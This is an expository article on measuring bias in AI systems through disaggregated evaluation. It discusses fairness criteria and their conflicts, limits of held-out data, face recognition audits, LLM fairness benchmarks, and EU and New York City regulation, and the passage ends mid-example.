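Disaggregated evaluation means measuring a model's performance separately for each subgroup of people, which someone can do without being able to retrain the model. It often reveals failures that an overall score hides, because the largest groups dominate that score. But the kind of bias it can reveal depends on where the test data come from, and groups can get unequal results even when the data are accurate and no better model is possible.

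### Running the test

The tester starts by choosing subgroups. In *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026) recommend choosing them before seeing any results and basing the choice on the decision at stake. In their example, an electricity supplier wants to know which households would respond to a new tariff by charging their cars at different times. Whether a household has its own charging point probably matters more here than its members' age or sex. They also advise combining the two or three most relevant attributes if the sample is large enough, and reporting the worst group's result alongside the average.

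Combining attributes can change the result considerably. The tool that UK police use to search the Police National Database returned false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people who were not in the database. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men, according to the full test report, the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

The tester also needs a measure. *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026) describes the procedure in an international standard, ISO/IEC 19795-10. The tester sets one threshold for everyone, then calculates how often the program matches two different people in each group and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. A single number, the Gini coefficient, summarises the inequality between groups:

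G = [D / (D − 1)] × Σᵢ Σⱼ |eᵢ − eⱼ| / (2D²ē)

D is the number of groups, eᵢ is the error rate in group i, and ē is the average of the groups' error rates. G is 0 if all the rates are equal and 1 if all the errors occur in one group. Two groups with error rates of 1% and 3% have a G of 0.5, as do two groups with rates of 0.001% and 0.003%, so G is hard to interpret without the rates.

Chance affects test results more for small groups than for large ones. The National Physical Laboratory tested the police tool on 401 volunteers, of whom 60 were Black women. It ran about ten searches per volunteer for people absent from the database, but photographs of the same woman tend to give similar results, so they add less information than photographs of different women. The margin of error for the 9.9% rate for Black women is about 5% to 15%. Even the lower figure is far above the rate for Black men.

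Testing many groups also produces false findings. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons between groups that don't differ, and accepts a 5% risk of a false finding in each, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%. A stricter limit for each comparison reduces this risk but makes real differences easier to miss.

A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test of a program that scans crowds for people on a watchlist. The program recognised 94% of the Black men on the list and 86% of the white men, but the laboratory could not rule out chance as the cause of the difference. According to Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), researchers at the University of Cambridge also found that the program recognised Black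 men best, a statistically significant result. The two studies don't contradict each other, because failing to rule out chance is not evidence that the groups are equal. The same caution applies to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), which reports that the algorithm for a new national police service has settings with "no significant demographic variation in performance".

### Three kinds of equality

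Testers commonly check for three kinds of equality. Suppose a model scores loan applicants on their risk of default, and the lender refuses everyone who scores above a cut-off.

- Equal selection rates, or demographic parity, means that the lender refuses the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates means that the lender wrongly refuses the same share of each group's good borrowers, and wrongly accepts the same share of each group's defaulters.
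- Equal calibration means that people with the same score default equally often, whichever group they belong to.

In the example below, a score of 80% or 20% is exactly right for everyone who receives it. The lender refuses applicants who score 80%.

| | 1,000 younger applicants | 1,000 older applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 80% | 500, of whom 400 would default | 200, of whom 160 would default |
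| Score of 20% | 500, of whom 100 would default | 800, of whom 160 would default |
| Base rate of default | 50% | 32% |
| Share refused | 50% | 20% |
| Good borrowers refused | 20% | 6% |
| Defaulters accepted | 20% | 50% |

The scores are equally well calibrated for both groups, but the selection rates and error rates differ. The lender could equalise the selection rates by also refusing 300 older applicants with a score of 20%, but it would then refuse some older people while accepting younger people with the same risk.

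A formula shows why the conflict is hard to avoid. Let p be a group's base rate of default, s the share of its defaulters whom the lender refuses, and v the share of its refused applicants who would have defaulted. Then

share of good borrowers refused = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) / v] × s

If s and v are the same for two groups but p differs, the share of good borrowers refused must also differ, unless the lender refuses nobody or never refuses a good borrower. Similarly, Pfohl and colleagues cite earlier research showing that when base rates differ, a model that predicts well for each group will be well calibrated but will usually have unequal selection rates and error rates.

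Unequal error rates therefore don't by themselves show a fault in the data or the training. In the example, every score equals the true risk, so the model's probabilities have neither data bias nor learning bias.

### Faults that held-out data cannot reveal

Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data and so have the same faults. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients in each of two districts, north and south, and 100 in each have a certain illness. Doctors diagnose every case in the north, but in the south they diagnose only the 50 cases among people who live near the clinic. The records include addresses, so a model can learn to predict the diagnoses perfectly.

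| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 100 | 100 |
| Recorded cases | 100 | 50 |
| Cases the model predicts | 100 | 50 |
| Accuracy on held-out records | 100% | 100% |
| Share of true cases found | 100% | 50% |

The model has no learning bias, because its output matches the data exactly. Testing each district separately on held-out records would give it a perfect score in both, although it misses half of the real cases in the south.

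An independent test would reveal the problem. If doctors carefully examined a random sample of 200 people in the south, they would expect to find about 20 cases, and the model would have found about 10 of them. With so few cases, the model's detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 30% to 70%, but even that wide a range is enough to disprove the perfect score.

Independent data can also correct for a test set with too few people from some groups. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a study of programs that label a face as female or male. A widely used collection of celebrity photographs was about 77.5% male and 83.5% white, and the developers of one face recognition system had reported 97.35% accuracy on it without separate figures by race or sex. Buolamwini and Gebru labelled two other collections by skin type and found that 79.6% of people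 in one and 86.2% in the other had lighter skin.

They then built a test set from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries that had many women in parliament and, between them, a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist assigned each person to one of six skin types. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type instead of race because racial categories differ between countries and people within one category can look very different. Women with darker skin made up 21.3% of the new set, compared with 4.4% of one of the older sets.

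The worst of the three commercial programs tested misclassified 34.7% of the women with darker skin, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of the men with lighter skin. Such a failure could go unnoticed on the older test sets because they included few women with darker skin. A program that misclassified 34.7% of these women and 0.8% of everyone else would have an overall error rate of 2.3% on a test set where these women are 4.4% of the people, and 8.0% on one where they are 21.3%.

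The new test set measured bias relative to the real world, because it compared the programs' answers with people's sex, as judged from their names, titles and photographs. It could not show whether the errors came from the training images or from the way the programs learned. The photographs were well-lit portraits of people facing the camera, so the error rates may have been different for everyday photographs.

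### Recent results for face recognition

Some current systems still have large gaps in error rates between groups. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) tested face recognition systems on a public collection of photographs. One system falsely matched Indian faces at 2.5 times the median rate and white faces at 0.3 times the median rate. Its rate for the highest group was 8.7 times its rate for the lowest, compared with 2.8 to 3.6 times for seven openly available systems. Using a different cut-off to identify duplicate photographs raised the 8.7 ratio to 15.7, so the way researchers clean a test set can affect the result.

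A test set can also be too easy to reveal a gap. *UFPR-PEs* (2026) tested face recognition on Brazilians who had stated their own race. On easy and medium photographs, the program identified people in every group almost perfectly. On hard photographs, it did best for white people, less well for Black people and those of mixed race, and worst for Indigenous people and those in the category *yellow*, which Brazil uses for people of East Asian descent.

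The threshold also matters. The table shows how the police database tool performed at three thresholds. A "correct match" means that the tool found someone who was in the database.

| Threshold | Correct matches: Asian / Black / white | False matches: Asian / Black / white |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 97.9% / 86.9% / 91.3% | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| 0.8 | 99.4% / 99.2% / 98.7% | 4.0% / 5.5% / 0.04% |
| 0.7 | 100% / 99.8% / 99.7% | 43.7% / 51.0% / 11.6% |

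An auditor who tested the tool only at a setting of 0.9 would conclude that it is worst at finding Black people who are in the database. With the same algorithm and photographs at 0.8, that gap almost disappears, but the tool makes far more false matches for Black and Asian people than for white people.

A false match mainly affects the innocent person in the database whose picture comes up, so the results also depend on whom the police search for. The National Physical Laboratory searched for people who were not in the database and examined the top candidates at a threshold of 0.7. With equal numbers of searches for each group, 37% of these candidates were Black women and 4% were white men. When the laboratory weighted the searches to match arrest statistics, the shares were 9% and 29%. It concluded that the mix of people in the searches can affect the outcome more than the algorithm's bias.

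Tests outside the laboratory can give very different results. In the Cambridge researchers' test, paid actors walked past police cameras, and the crowd-scanning program recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory had measured 89% at the same threshold, using video from earlier police operations.

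The type of error is a clue to its cause. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that failures to match two pictures of the same person depend strongly on image quality. For example, poor lighting may leave dark-skinned people underexposed, or a camera may not adjust for someone very tall. Too few training images of a group can cause false match rates to differ between groups even when every picture is excellent. A gap in false match rates on good portraits is therefore a reason to examine the training data, but it doesn't prove that the data caused the gap.

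### Unequal accuracy without a fault

Even the best possible predictor can also give groups unequal results. Suppose a model knows every patient's true risk of an illness and predicts illness whenever the risk is above 50%. Half of the younger patients have a 10% risk and half have a 90% risk. Half of the older patients have a 40% risk and half have a 60% risk. On average, the model will be wrong about 10% of the younger patients and 40% of the older patients.

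The model predicts correctly for 90% of the younger patients and 60% of the older ones. The data are accurate, the model has learned them perfectly, and the base rate is 50% in both groups. Outcomes for the older patients are harder to predict from the available information, so more records of the same kind would not close the gap.

Pfohl and colleagues show that one should generally expect unequal performance when groups differ. They ask what the best possible predictor would do in four causal situations. In two of them, a person's details affect the outcome, as when smoking causes disease, and in the other two the outcome affects the details, as when a disease causes symptoms. The table describes a predictor that is not given the person's group, and the examples are invented.

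| Case | How the groups differ | Example | Equal calibration guaranteed? | Equal error rates guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The details differ, but the same details mean the same risk | One group smokes more, and smoking is equally harmful in both | Yes | No |
| Outcome shift | The details are alike, but the same details mean a different risk | Both groups smoke equally, but one also breathes polluted air that nobody recorded | No | No |
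| Label shift | The outcome is more common in one group but looks the same in both | An infection is more common in one city but causes the same symptoms | No | Yes |
| Presentation shift | The outcome is equally common but looks different | A disease causes different symptoms in women and men | No | No |

Real groups may differ in several of these ways at once, and then the table guarantees neither kind of equality.

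If the predictor also receives the person's group, equal calibration is guaranteed in every case, but equal error rates are no longer guaranteed under label shift. In the infection example, a fever is more likely to mean infection in the city where the infection is more common. A predictor that receives the city as an input will diagnose the infection in more of the people with a fever there, including more who don't have it. Its risk estimates are better than before, but its error rates now differ between the cities.

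In all of these cases, the best possible predictor may perform better for some groups than for others. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance is an unreliable sign of fairness when representative data reflect real disparities. Their argument assumes that accurate prediction for every group is the right goal, but they warn against taking this for granted.

### Comparing people with similar details

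To find out whether a difference between groups explains a gap in performance, Pfohl and colleagues recommend a weighted comparison alongside the ordinary one. The tester chooses something to hold constant, V, such as the patients' symptoms. For a group a, the tester then reweights the whole population so that it has the same mix of V as the group:

Mₐ = Σ wᵢ mᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = P(A = a | Vᵢ)

Tₐ = (average of m in group a) − Mₐ

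Here mᵢ is the performance for person i, for example 1 if the prediction was right and 0 if it was wrong. The weight wᵢ is the probability that someone with that person's value of V belongs to group a. If Tₐ is zero, differences in V can account for the gap between the group and the population.

Suppose a model is right for 95% of patients with clear symptoms and 70% of patients with vague ones, whatever their sex. In a group of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, 800 of the men and 400 of the women have clear symptoms. The model is then right for 90% of the men, 80% of the women, and 85% of all the patients.

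To calculate M for women, the tester gives each patient with clear symptoms a weight of 400/1,200, because 400 of the 1,200 such patients are women. Each patient with vague symptoms gets a weight of 600/800. The weighted population has 40% clear and 60% vague symptoms, like the women, and an accuracy of

0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%

T is therefore zero, and the women's more frequent vague symptoms explain the whole gap.

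Suppose instead that the model is right about 60% of women with vague symptoms and still 70% of men with them. The women's accuracy falls to 74%. M also falls, to 75.5%, because most patients with vague symptoms are women. T is only −1.5 points, although the model is ten points less accurate for women with vague symptoms than for men with them. Pfohl and colleagues also describe weights that compare two groups directly, which would give −6 points here, but these comparisons can become unstable when few members of one group resemble members of the other.

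If V is the details that the model receives, and the group isn't one of them, the comparison tests whether people with the same details have the same risk in every group. If V is the model's own score, the comparison tests for equal calibration across groups.

The method does not distinguish an unavoidable gap from one caused by poor training. Suppose a model guesses at random whenever symptoms are vague. In those cases it would be correct about half the time for both women and men, so T would be zero, but women would suffer more from a fault that better training might fix.

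Holding the score constant has a similar weakness. In the earlier example, half of the younger patients became ill, so a model could give all of them a score of 50% and be perfectly calibrated while ignoring the information that made 90% accuracy possible. If groups have almost no details in common, holding the details constant seems to explain any gap between them, because hardly anyone in one group can be matched with a similar person in the other.

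### When the data leave people out

All of these comparisons can fail if the test data leave out some kinds of people. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, a person's chance of entering the data depended on their group and outcome. The chance was 80% for people without the outcome in both groups, but for people with the outcome it was 50% in one group and 25% in the other.

If 100 people in each group have a true risk of 50%, about 50 of them in each group will have the outcome. In the group where people with the outcome have a 50% chance of entering the data, about 25 of them enter, along with 40 people without it, so the apparent risk is 38%. In the other group, about 12.5 people with the outcome and 40 without it enter, so the apparent risk is 24%. A model that fits these data perfectly will give unequal scores to people with equal risks, and both scores will match the held-out data.

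Selection can also make a model equally wrong for everyone. In another simulation, people with the outcome had an 80% chance of entering the data and people without it had a 40% chance, whatever their group. Someone with a true risk of 50% then appears to have a risk of 67%. Because the error is the same in both groups, comparing their calibration would not reveal it.

If a person's entry into the data depends only on their group or on details that the model receives, the best predictor that uses both remains correct for the whole population. But the test data alone can't show whether entry depends on anything else.

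### The census experiments

Pfohl and colleagues tried the weighted comparison on US census survey data from California for 2013 to 2018. One model predicted whether each of about 950,000 working adults earned more than $50,000. The share who did ranged from 20.0% among Hispanic people to 50.4% among white people. Another model predicted whether each of about 730,000 people with low incomes had public health insurance. The share who did ranged from 28.6% among Asian people to 50.7% among Black people.

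For insurance, the model's inputs did not generally explain the differences in performance between groups. Adding race and ethnicity as inputs improved predictions for nearly every group. For income, adding them helped less, and the other inputs explained more of the differences. The income data therefore looked more like covariate shift, in which people with the same input values have the same chance of the outcome whatever their group.

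Calibration was good overall, but the income model's scores were miscalibrated for the smallest group, which combined Native Americans, Alaska Natives, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. Training a separate model for each group corrected the scores, but adding race and ethnicity as an input did not. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted this group poorly because the group had only 8,910 people. A developer who assumed that the model was already the best possible predictor would have missed this problem.

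These experiments show that the method can distinguish between explanations in real data, but not that it finds the true one, because nobody knows what actually causes the differences. The evidence for the theory comes from the simulations, where Pfohl and colleagues set the causes themselves and the results generally matched their predictions.

### Right on average and wrong in every group

A system can match the population average and still be wrong about every subgroup. Kutzner and colleagues warn of this in synthetic survey respondents, which are language models that answer questions in place of people. Suppose 70% of younger people and 30% of older people support a road toll, and the two groups are equally large, so overall support is 50%. If half of the simulated respondents in each group support the toll, the overall figure is right, but the figure for each group is off by 20 percentage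 points.

A language model could produce this result if its training text included the national poll but not the breakdown by age. Kutzner and colleagues also point to groups with little training text about them, such as older people and people with low incomes. Models trained to be helpful are also bad at imitating people who don't know that an option exists or can't manage the application. A simulated survey may therefore overestimate how many people would take up a benefit, especially in groups where these difficulties are common.

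Separate figures for each group would reveal the error in the toll example, but only if enough real people had answered the same question. Kutzner and colleagues say that 30 human respondents per group are too few to support a strong claim either way. If 15 of the 30 support the toll, the margin of error is about plus or minus 18 percentage points.

Simulated respondents can match the average answer of every group and still misrepresent the range of opinion within a group. If half of a group rates a policy 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8, simulated respondents who all answer 5 have the right average but show none of the disagreement. Kutzner and colleagues therefore recommend also comparing the spread of answers within each group.

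### Which test measures which bias

The table lists what common tests can show about bias against the real world (comparing the model's output with the world), data bias (comparing the training data with the world) and learning bias (comparing the output with the training data). None of these tests shows why a bias arose, and finding that out may require retraining the model.

| Test | Output with world | Data with world | Output with data |
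|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data from the training source, by subgroup | Only if the source is representative and its labels are true | No | Yes |
| The same held-out data, weighted to compare people with similar details | Only under the same conditions | No | Partly: it shows whether the mix of people explains a gap, but can't rule out poor training |
| Independent test set with carefully checked labels, by subgroup | Yes, for the kinds of people and conditions it covers | No | No |
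| Both held-out data and an independent test set | Yes, within the same limits | Suggestive: a drop on the independent set may mean biased data or just a harder test | Yes |
| Training data against population statistics | No | Yes for the groups' shares, but not for wrong labels | No |
| Fresh checks on a random sample of the training records | No | Yes for wrong labels, but not for missing people | No |
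| Output against population statistics, by subgroup | Yes for shares and averages, but not for errors about individuals | No | No |
| Output against the population average only | Only the overall difference, because errors in subgroups can cancel | No | No |

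## Whether the real world is the right standard

An AI system can match the real world exactly and still help to repeat an injustice. Suppose a city's banks refused mortgages to everyone in one district for forty years. Families elsewhere built up savings in their houses, but families in the district could not, so they have less to fall back on when someone loses a job. When a new lender makes trial loans to a random sample of applicants, 20% of those from the district default, compared with 10% of those from elsewhere, and the lender's model learns both rates perfectly.

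This is historical bias. The data match the population and the model matches the data, so there is neither data bias nor learning bias, and the model is unbiased under the real-world definition. But the lender earns $3,000 on a loan that is repaid and loses $17,000 on a default, so it expects to profit only from applicants whose risk of default is below 15%, and it refuses everyone in the district. Those families keep renting, and their children will probably apply one day with the same lack of savings, so refusing loans based on the prediction helps keep it accurate.

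The hospital program had a different fault, which was that it predicted costs instead of needs. Comparing its predictions with patients' health exposed this. The lender's model predicts what the lender wants to know, so an independent test with perfect labels would only confirm that it is right.

The default rates can't show that anything unjust happened. A second district might also have a rate of 20% because many of its residents are students with irregular incomes, and few people would call that an injustice. Telling the two districts apart requires knowing their history and judging which parts of it were wrong. The same is true of the figure that 20% of engineers are women. Some of the shortage may come from employers who turned women away and some from women who preferred other work, and people who agree on the figure can disagree about how much of the shortage is unjust.

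### The case for matching the world

Someone who asks a language model what share of engineers are women wants the true figure, which is 20%. An answer of 50% would be false, even if the motive were good. It would also be useless to a campaign for more women in engineering, which needs the true figure to show that there is a problem. In the city where banks refused mortgages, the gap between 20% and 10% is the best evidence of the damage the banks did, and a model adjusted to hide the gap would conceal that evidence.

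Replacing labour statistics with an ideal also risks steering users without their knowledge. The developer decides how a profession should look to everyone who uses the system, and users can't look up and check an unpublished ideal as they can labour statistics.

One reply is that choosing a statistic also involves a judgement. An image generator has users all over the world, so it isn't obvious that the engineers it depicts should match the demographics of American engineers. Gupta and Brown's trouble with "cleaner" also shows how much a figure can depend on which workers one counts. This is a good reason to state which population one has chosen, but a weaker reason to give up on facts, because no reasonable choice of population would make half of all engineers women.

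A better reply is that many outputs contain no factual claim. A novelist who writes about a female engineer says nothing false about engineering, and a program's drawing of one is not false either. Only a large collection of pictures can misrepresent the profession, and most users never see one.

Pictures can still change people's beliefs about how common a group is, according to user studies cited in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026). If so, a generator that draws women as 10% of engineers makes engineering seem more male than it is, and one that draws them as 50% makes the shortage of women seem to be over. Matching the workforce would probably mislead people least. Someone could prefer 50% because they think encouraging girls to become engineers is worth some false beliefs about the present, but they should admit that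 those false beliefs are a drawback.

### The case for another standard

The argument against the real-world standard is strongest for decisions. When the lender refuses an applicant, it changes that person's life because of what other people in the district did. Its prediction for the group is accurate, but of every 100 applicants it turns away there, 80 would have repaid.

Stereotypes in pictures raise a similar objection. Smith and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the prompt "a person stealing" produced pictures of people with dark skin, although the prompt didn't mention race. Arrest statistics would not justify these pictures. Even a perfect count of thieves would not require a program to give a thief any particular skin colour, because the prompt didn't ask for statistics and most people with dark skin are not thieves.

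Defenders of the real-world standard can answer that changing a prediction does not change the risk. Suppose the developers make the lender's model predict 10% for everyone. The lender makes 100 loans in the district and expects to earn

90 × $3,000 − 10 × $17,000 = $100,000

but 20 of the borrowers default, so it actually gets

80 × $3,000 − 20 × $17,000 = −$100,000

Twenty families also end up with debts they can't pay. The false prediction has not undone the injustice, and everyone who relied on it is surprised by the result.

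This is a good objection to making false predictions, but not to lending despite accurate ones. The model could report the true 20%, and the lender or the government could decide to make the loans anyway. People would then know the expected loss of $1,000 per loan in advance, and could argue about who should pay it or whether the money would do more good as help with deposits. For systems like this one, both sides can get most of what they want if the model describes the world accurately and people decide openly what to do about it.

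### Describing and deciding

Language models make this separation harder, because people may ask the same model for both a forecast and a decision. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models distinguish the two. Its Normative–Descriptive Calibration Benchmark, released in November 2026, contains 697 pairs of invented people across hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. The people in each pair have identical qualifications, but one belongs to a historically privileged group, usually white men, and the other to a marginalised group, such as Black working-class women.

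The researchers asked six models about every pair in two ways: who is likely to get the job, flat or other outcome, and who should get it. Another model then sorted the answers by which person they favoured, if either, and agreed with a human reader on 98.8% of a sample. The main score is

separation = share of equal answers to "who should" − share of equal answers to "who is likely"

A model scores close to 1 if it predicts that people will be treated unequally but treats them equally itself. The table gives averages over the six areas.

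| Model | Equal answers to "who should" | Equal answers to "who is likely" | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 24% | +0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70% | 18% | +0.52 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66% | 22% | +0.43 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 26% | +0.42 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 73% | +0.06 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 98% | −0.14 |

In one example, two equally qualified technicians of different races compete for an interview. Claude Opus 4.6 predicted that the white candidate would get it, citing documented discrimination, but picked the other candidate when asked who should get it. GPT-5.5 treated the two as equal on both questions. An older test of stereotyping hardly distinguishes the six models, which all answered between 91% and 95% of its questions correctly.

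The separation score doesn't measure whether the forecasts are true, because nobody compared them with real hiring or admissions figures. A model loses as many points for sensibly declining to guess as for denying that discrimination exists. In education, when three of the models predicted unequal outcomes, they mostly predicted that the marginalised candidate would do better, and the benchmark can't show whether those predictions were right.

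The score also depends on a view of what a fair decision is. Bhargava and colleagues set equal treatment of equally qualified people as the target, while acknowledging that supporters of affirmative action might want the marginalised candidate to win a tie. They argue that the score is meaningful on either view. But a model that always broke ties in favour of the marginalised candidate would never give an equal answer to "who should", so its separation could not rise above zero, however well it distinguished forecasts from decisions.

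The prompt's wording strongly affected the results. In hiring and housing, the "who should" prompt ended with an instruction to select one candidate, so an equal answer meant disobeying it. Without that instruction, GPT-5.5's average rose from −0.14 to +0.02. In a smaller test with simpler prompts, removing the word "likely" cut GPT-OSS 120B's score from +0.51 to +0.06, presumably because the prompt no longer made clear whether to predict or to decide.

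The order of the candidates mattered even more when the models had to choose. The main tests always listed the privileged candidate first. To see whether this affected the results, Bhargava and colleagues reversed the order and gave each model a direction score, which is +1 if all its unequal answers favour the privileged candidate and −1 if they all favour the other. In hiring decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 with the privileged candidate first and −0.91 with that candidate second. Half the sum of the two scores measures the preference for a group, and half the difference measures the preference for a position:

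group: (0.68 − 0.91) / 2 ≈ −0.11

position: (0.68 + 0.91) / 2 ≈ +0.80

The model strongly favoured whoever came first and slightly favoured marginalised candidates. An auditor who had used only the original order would have reported a strong bias towards privileged candidates. All six models showed the same pattern in hiring, with position effects from +0.42 to +0.80 and group effects from −0.11 to −0.58. An employer who asks a model to compare two applicants should therefore ask once in each order.

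### When groups should be treated differently

Equal treatment isn't always right, even when the question is what should happen. In February 2024, people asked Gemini, Google's AI assistant, for pictures of German soldiers in 1943, and it drew some Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era uniforms. It made similar mistakes with popes and the founders of the United States. Within days, Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, and it began restoring the feature that August. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained in a blog post that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts that clearly shouldn't produce a range.

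A request for "a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's race, so Google could reasonably choose to show a variety of people. A request for a German soldier in 1943 refers to a particular army, and historians know a good deal about who served in it. The correction moved pictures of doctors towards an ideal, but it also made pictures of these soldiers less accurate. The episode is strong evidence against applying one correction to every prompt, but little evidence about whether variety is a good aim for pictures of doctors.

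Wang, Phan and colleagues open *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) with the Gemini pictures and argue that they are part of a wider problem. Fairness tests for language models usually reward a model for treating all groups alike. A model that ignored group differences could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 such tests the researchers reviewed. But some differences are real and relevant. The US military draft has applied to men but not women, and a shop that bans hats may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap.

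Wang and colleagues divide tests into three kinds. Descriptive tests ask about facts, such as which religious groups could more reasonably claim asylum from a given country. Normative tests ask for a value judgement, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Correlation tests don't specify the aim. "The woman worked as…" could be completed with a typical job or an inspiring one, and a request for a picture of an engineer is similarly ambiguous. For such cases, the researchers recommend giving users a choice. For example, Google's translation program has offered both "she is a doctor" and "he is a doctor" for the Turkish sentence *o bir doktor*, which doesn't specify gender.

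The researchers then wrote four descriptive and four normative tests, each with 1,000 questions in which the groups should be treated differently and 1,000 in which they should not. They used two scores:

difference awareness = A / (A + B + C)

contextual awareness = A / (A + D + E)

On questions where a difference between groups matters, A counts the times the model picks the right group, B the times it picks the wrong group, and C the times it answers that there is no difference. D and E count the times it picks one group or the other when it should treat them alike. If a model correctly answers 600 of 1,000 questions where a difference matters, and wrongly distinguishes between groups on 200 questions where it doesn't, its difference awareness is 0.60 and its contextual awareness is 600/800, or 0.75. Guessing would give about 0.33 on both.

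Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored almost perfectly on two popular fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. Among the ten models tested, all from 2024, the more capable ones were better at telling the two kinds of question apart but no better at recognising differences. Instructions to be unbiased nearly always lowered difference awareness. For example, a model could correctly answer that women were overrepresented in an occupation but, when told to be fair, answer that neither sex was. This resembles what happened with Gemini, where a general instruction to be fair overrode a fact. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences also led them to draw distinctions where they shouldn't have.

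The low scores on the descriptive tests are clear failures, since those questions have factual answers. The normative tests are more debatable. One question is whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans, white Americans or neither into a particular occupation, and the test counts "Black Americans" as correct where they are underrepresented. A model that answered "neither" might fail to recognize the disparity, or it might recognize it and reflect the view that employers should ignore race. Wang and colleagues accept that people may reject some of the values behind these tests and advise them to pick the tests that suit their purpose.

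Models may also have more information about group differences than their answers suggest. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna, answer the normative questions in two steps. Each model first determined whether the situation called for different treatment, then chose an answer. This method gave the best difference awareness of the five compared in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often apply the easy rule of treating everyone alike instead of working through a hard question.

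The improvement is good evidence that the models already had some of the ability, although the first step also indicated to them that different treatment was an option. The method did not remove the problem entirely. Some models applied the easy rule in the first step instead of the second, and giving them the correct answer to the first step did not always improve their answer to the second.

### Targets that few researchers defend

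In a survey published in April 2026, Smith and colleagues reviewed research from 2022 to 2025 on bias in image generators. They found three common targets: equal shares for every group, shares that match official statistics, and equal quality for every group, for example in how well the pictures follow the prompt. The first two usually conflict, as they do for engineers, so choosing between them calls for an explanation. Smith and colleagues found that researchers largely did not defend precise targets such as an even split.

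An even split is easy to calculate but may hide other problems. An image generator could make half of its engineers women but show all the women taking notes while the men build things. Using official statistics as the standard also needs justification, because the fact that 20% of engineers are women doesn't by itself show that 20% of the engineers in generated pictures should be women.

The most defensible split depends on the use. A publisher of careers leaflets for schools could defend an even split because it wants to tell every pupil that the job is open to them. Somebody illustrating a report on the current workforce would have a much better case for 20%. A general-purpose generator serves both customers, which is a reason to let them specify the split they want.

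Most of the research also lacked a rule for deciding when a model is close enough to its target. The survey distinguishes "target fairness", which defines only an ideal, from "threshold fairness", which also sets how large a departure from it is acceptable. It gives only two papers as clear examples of threshold fairness. One older study used a margin of five percentage points and found that 8 of 43 occupations were within that margin of the US workforce.

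A threshold affects how much testing an auditor needs. Suppose the target is 20% women, the margin is five points, and 17% of the engineers in a sample of a generator's pictures are women. With 100 pictures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 24%, so the auditor can't say whether the generator passes. With 1,400 pictures, the range narrows to between 15% and 19%, and the generator passes. Smith and colleagues think that exploratory studies can do without a threshold, but that anyone who claims to have made a model fair should state one. A threshold doesn't justify the target, though, so a generator can pass a precise test against a target that nobody has defended.

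### Standards in law

Laws on AI bias also differ in what they compare. Suppose a hiring tool recommends 60 of 200 male applicants (30%) and 27 of 150 female applicants (18%). It predicts job performance accurately, and its records represent the applicants well. The men tend to perform better because local employers refused for years to train women.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act mainly compares data with the real world. According to the European Commission's *Article 10*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, the data for high-risk systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible for the intended purpose. A recital quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu extends these requirements to the labels. Developers must also state what they assume the data measure, which could have drawn attention to the use of cost as a stand-in for health.

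The hiring tool's data would probably pass these requirements. But Article 10 also requires an examination for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and measures against any that are found. This second standard could catch historical bias that a check for representative data would miss. The article has no rule for conflicts between the two standards, for example when the best remedy is to give extra weight to records of trained women, which makes the data less representative.

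These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed, and do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and credit. For systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also lets more organisations use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

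**New York City's Local Law 144.** This law compares one group's results with another's. An employer may not use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and calculated the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, a figure called the impact ratio in Paul Hastings' *The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection Issues Final Rules*. For women in the example, it is

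18% / 30% = 0.60

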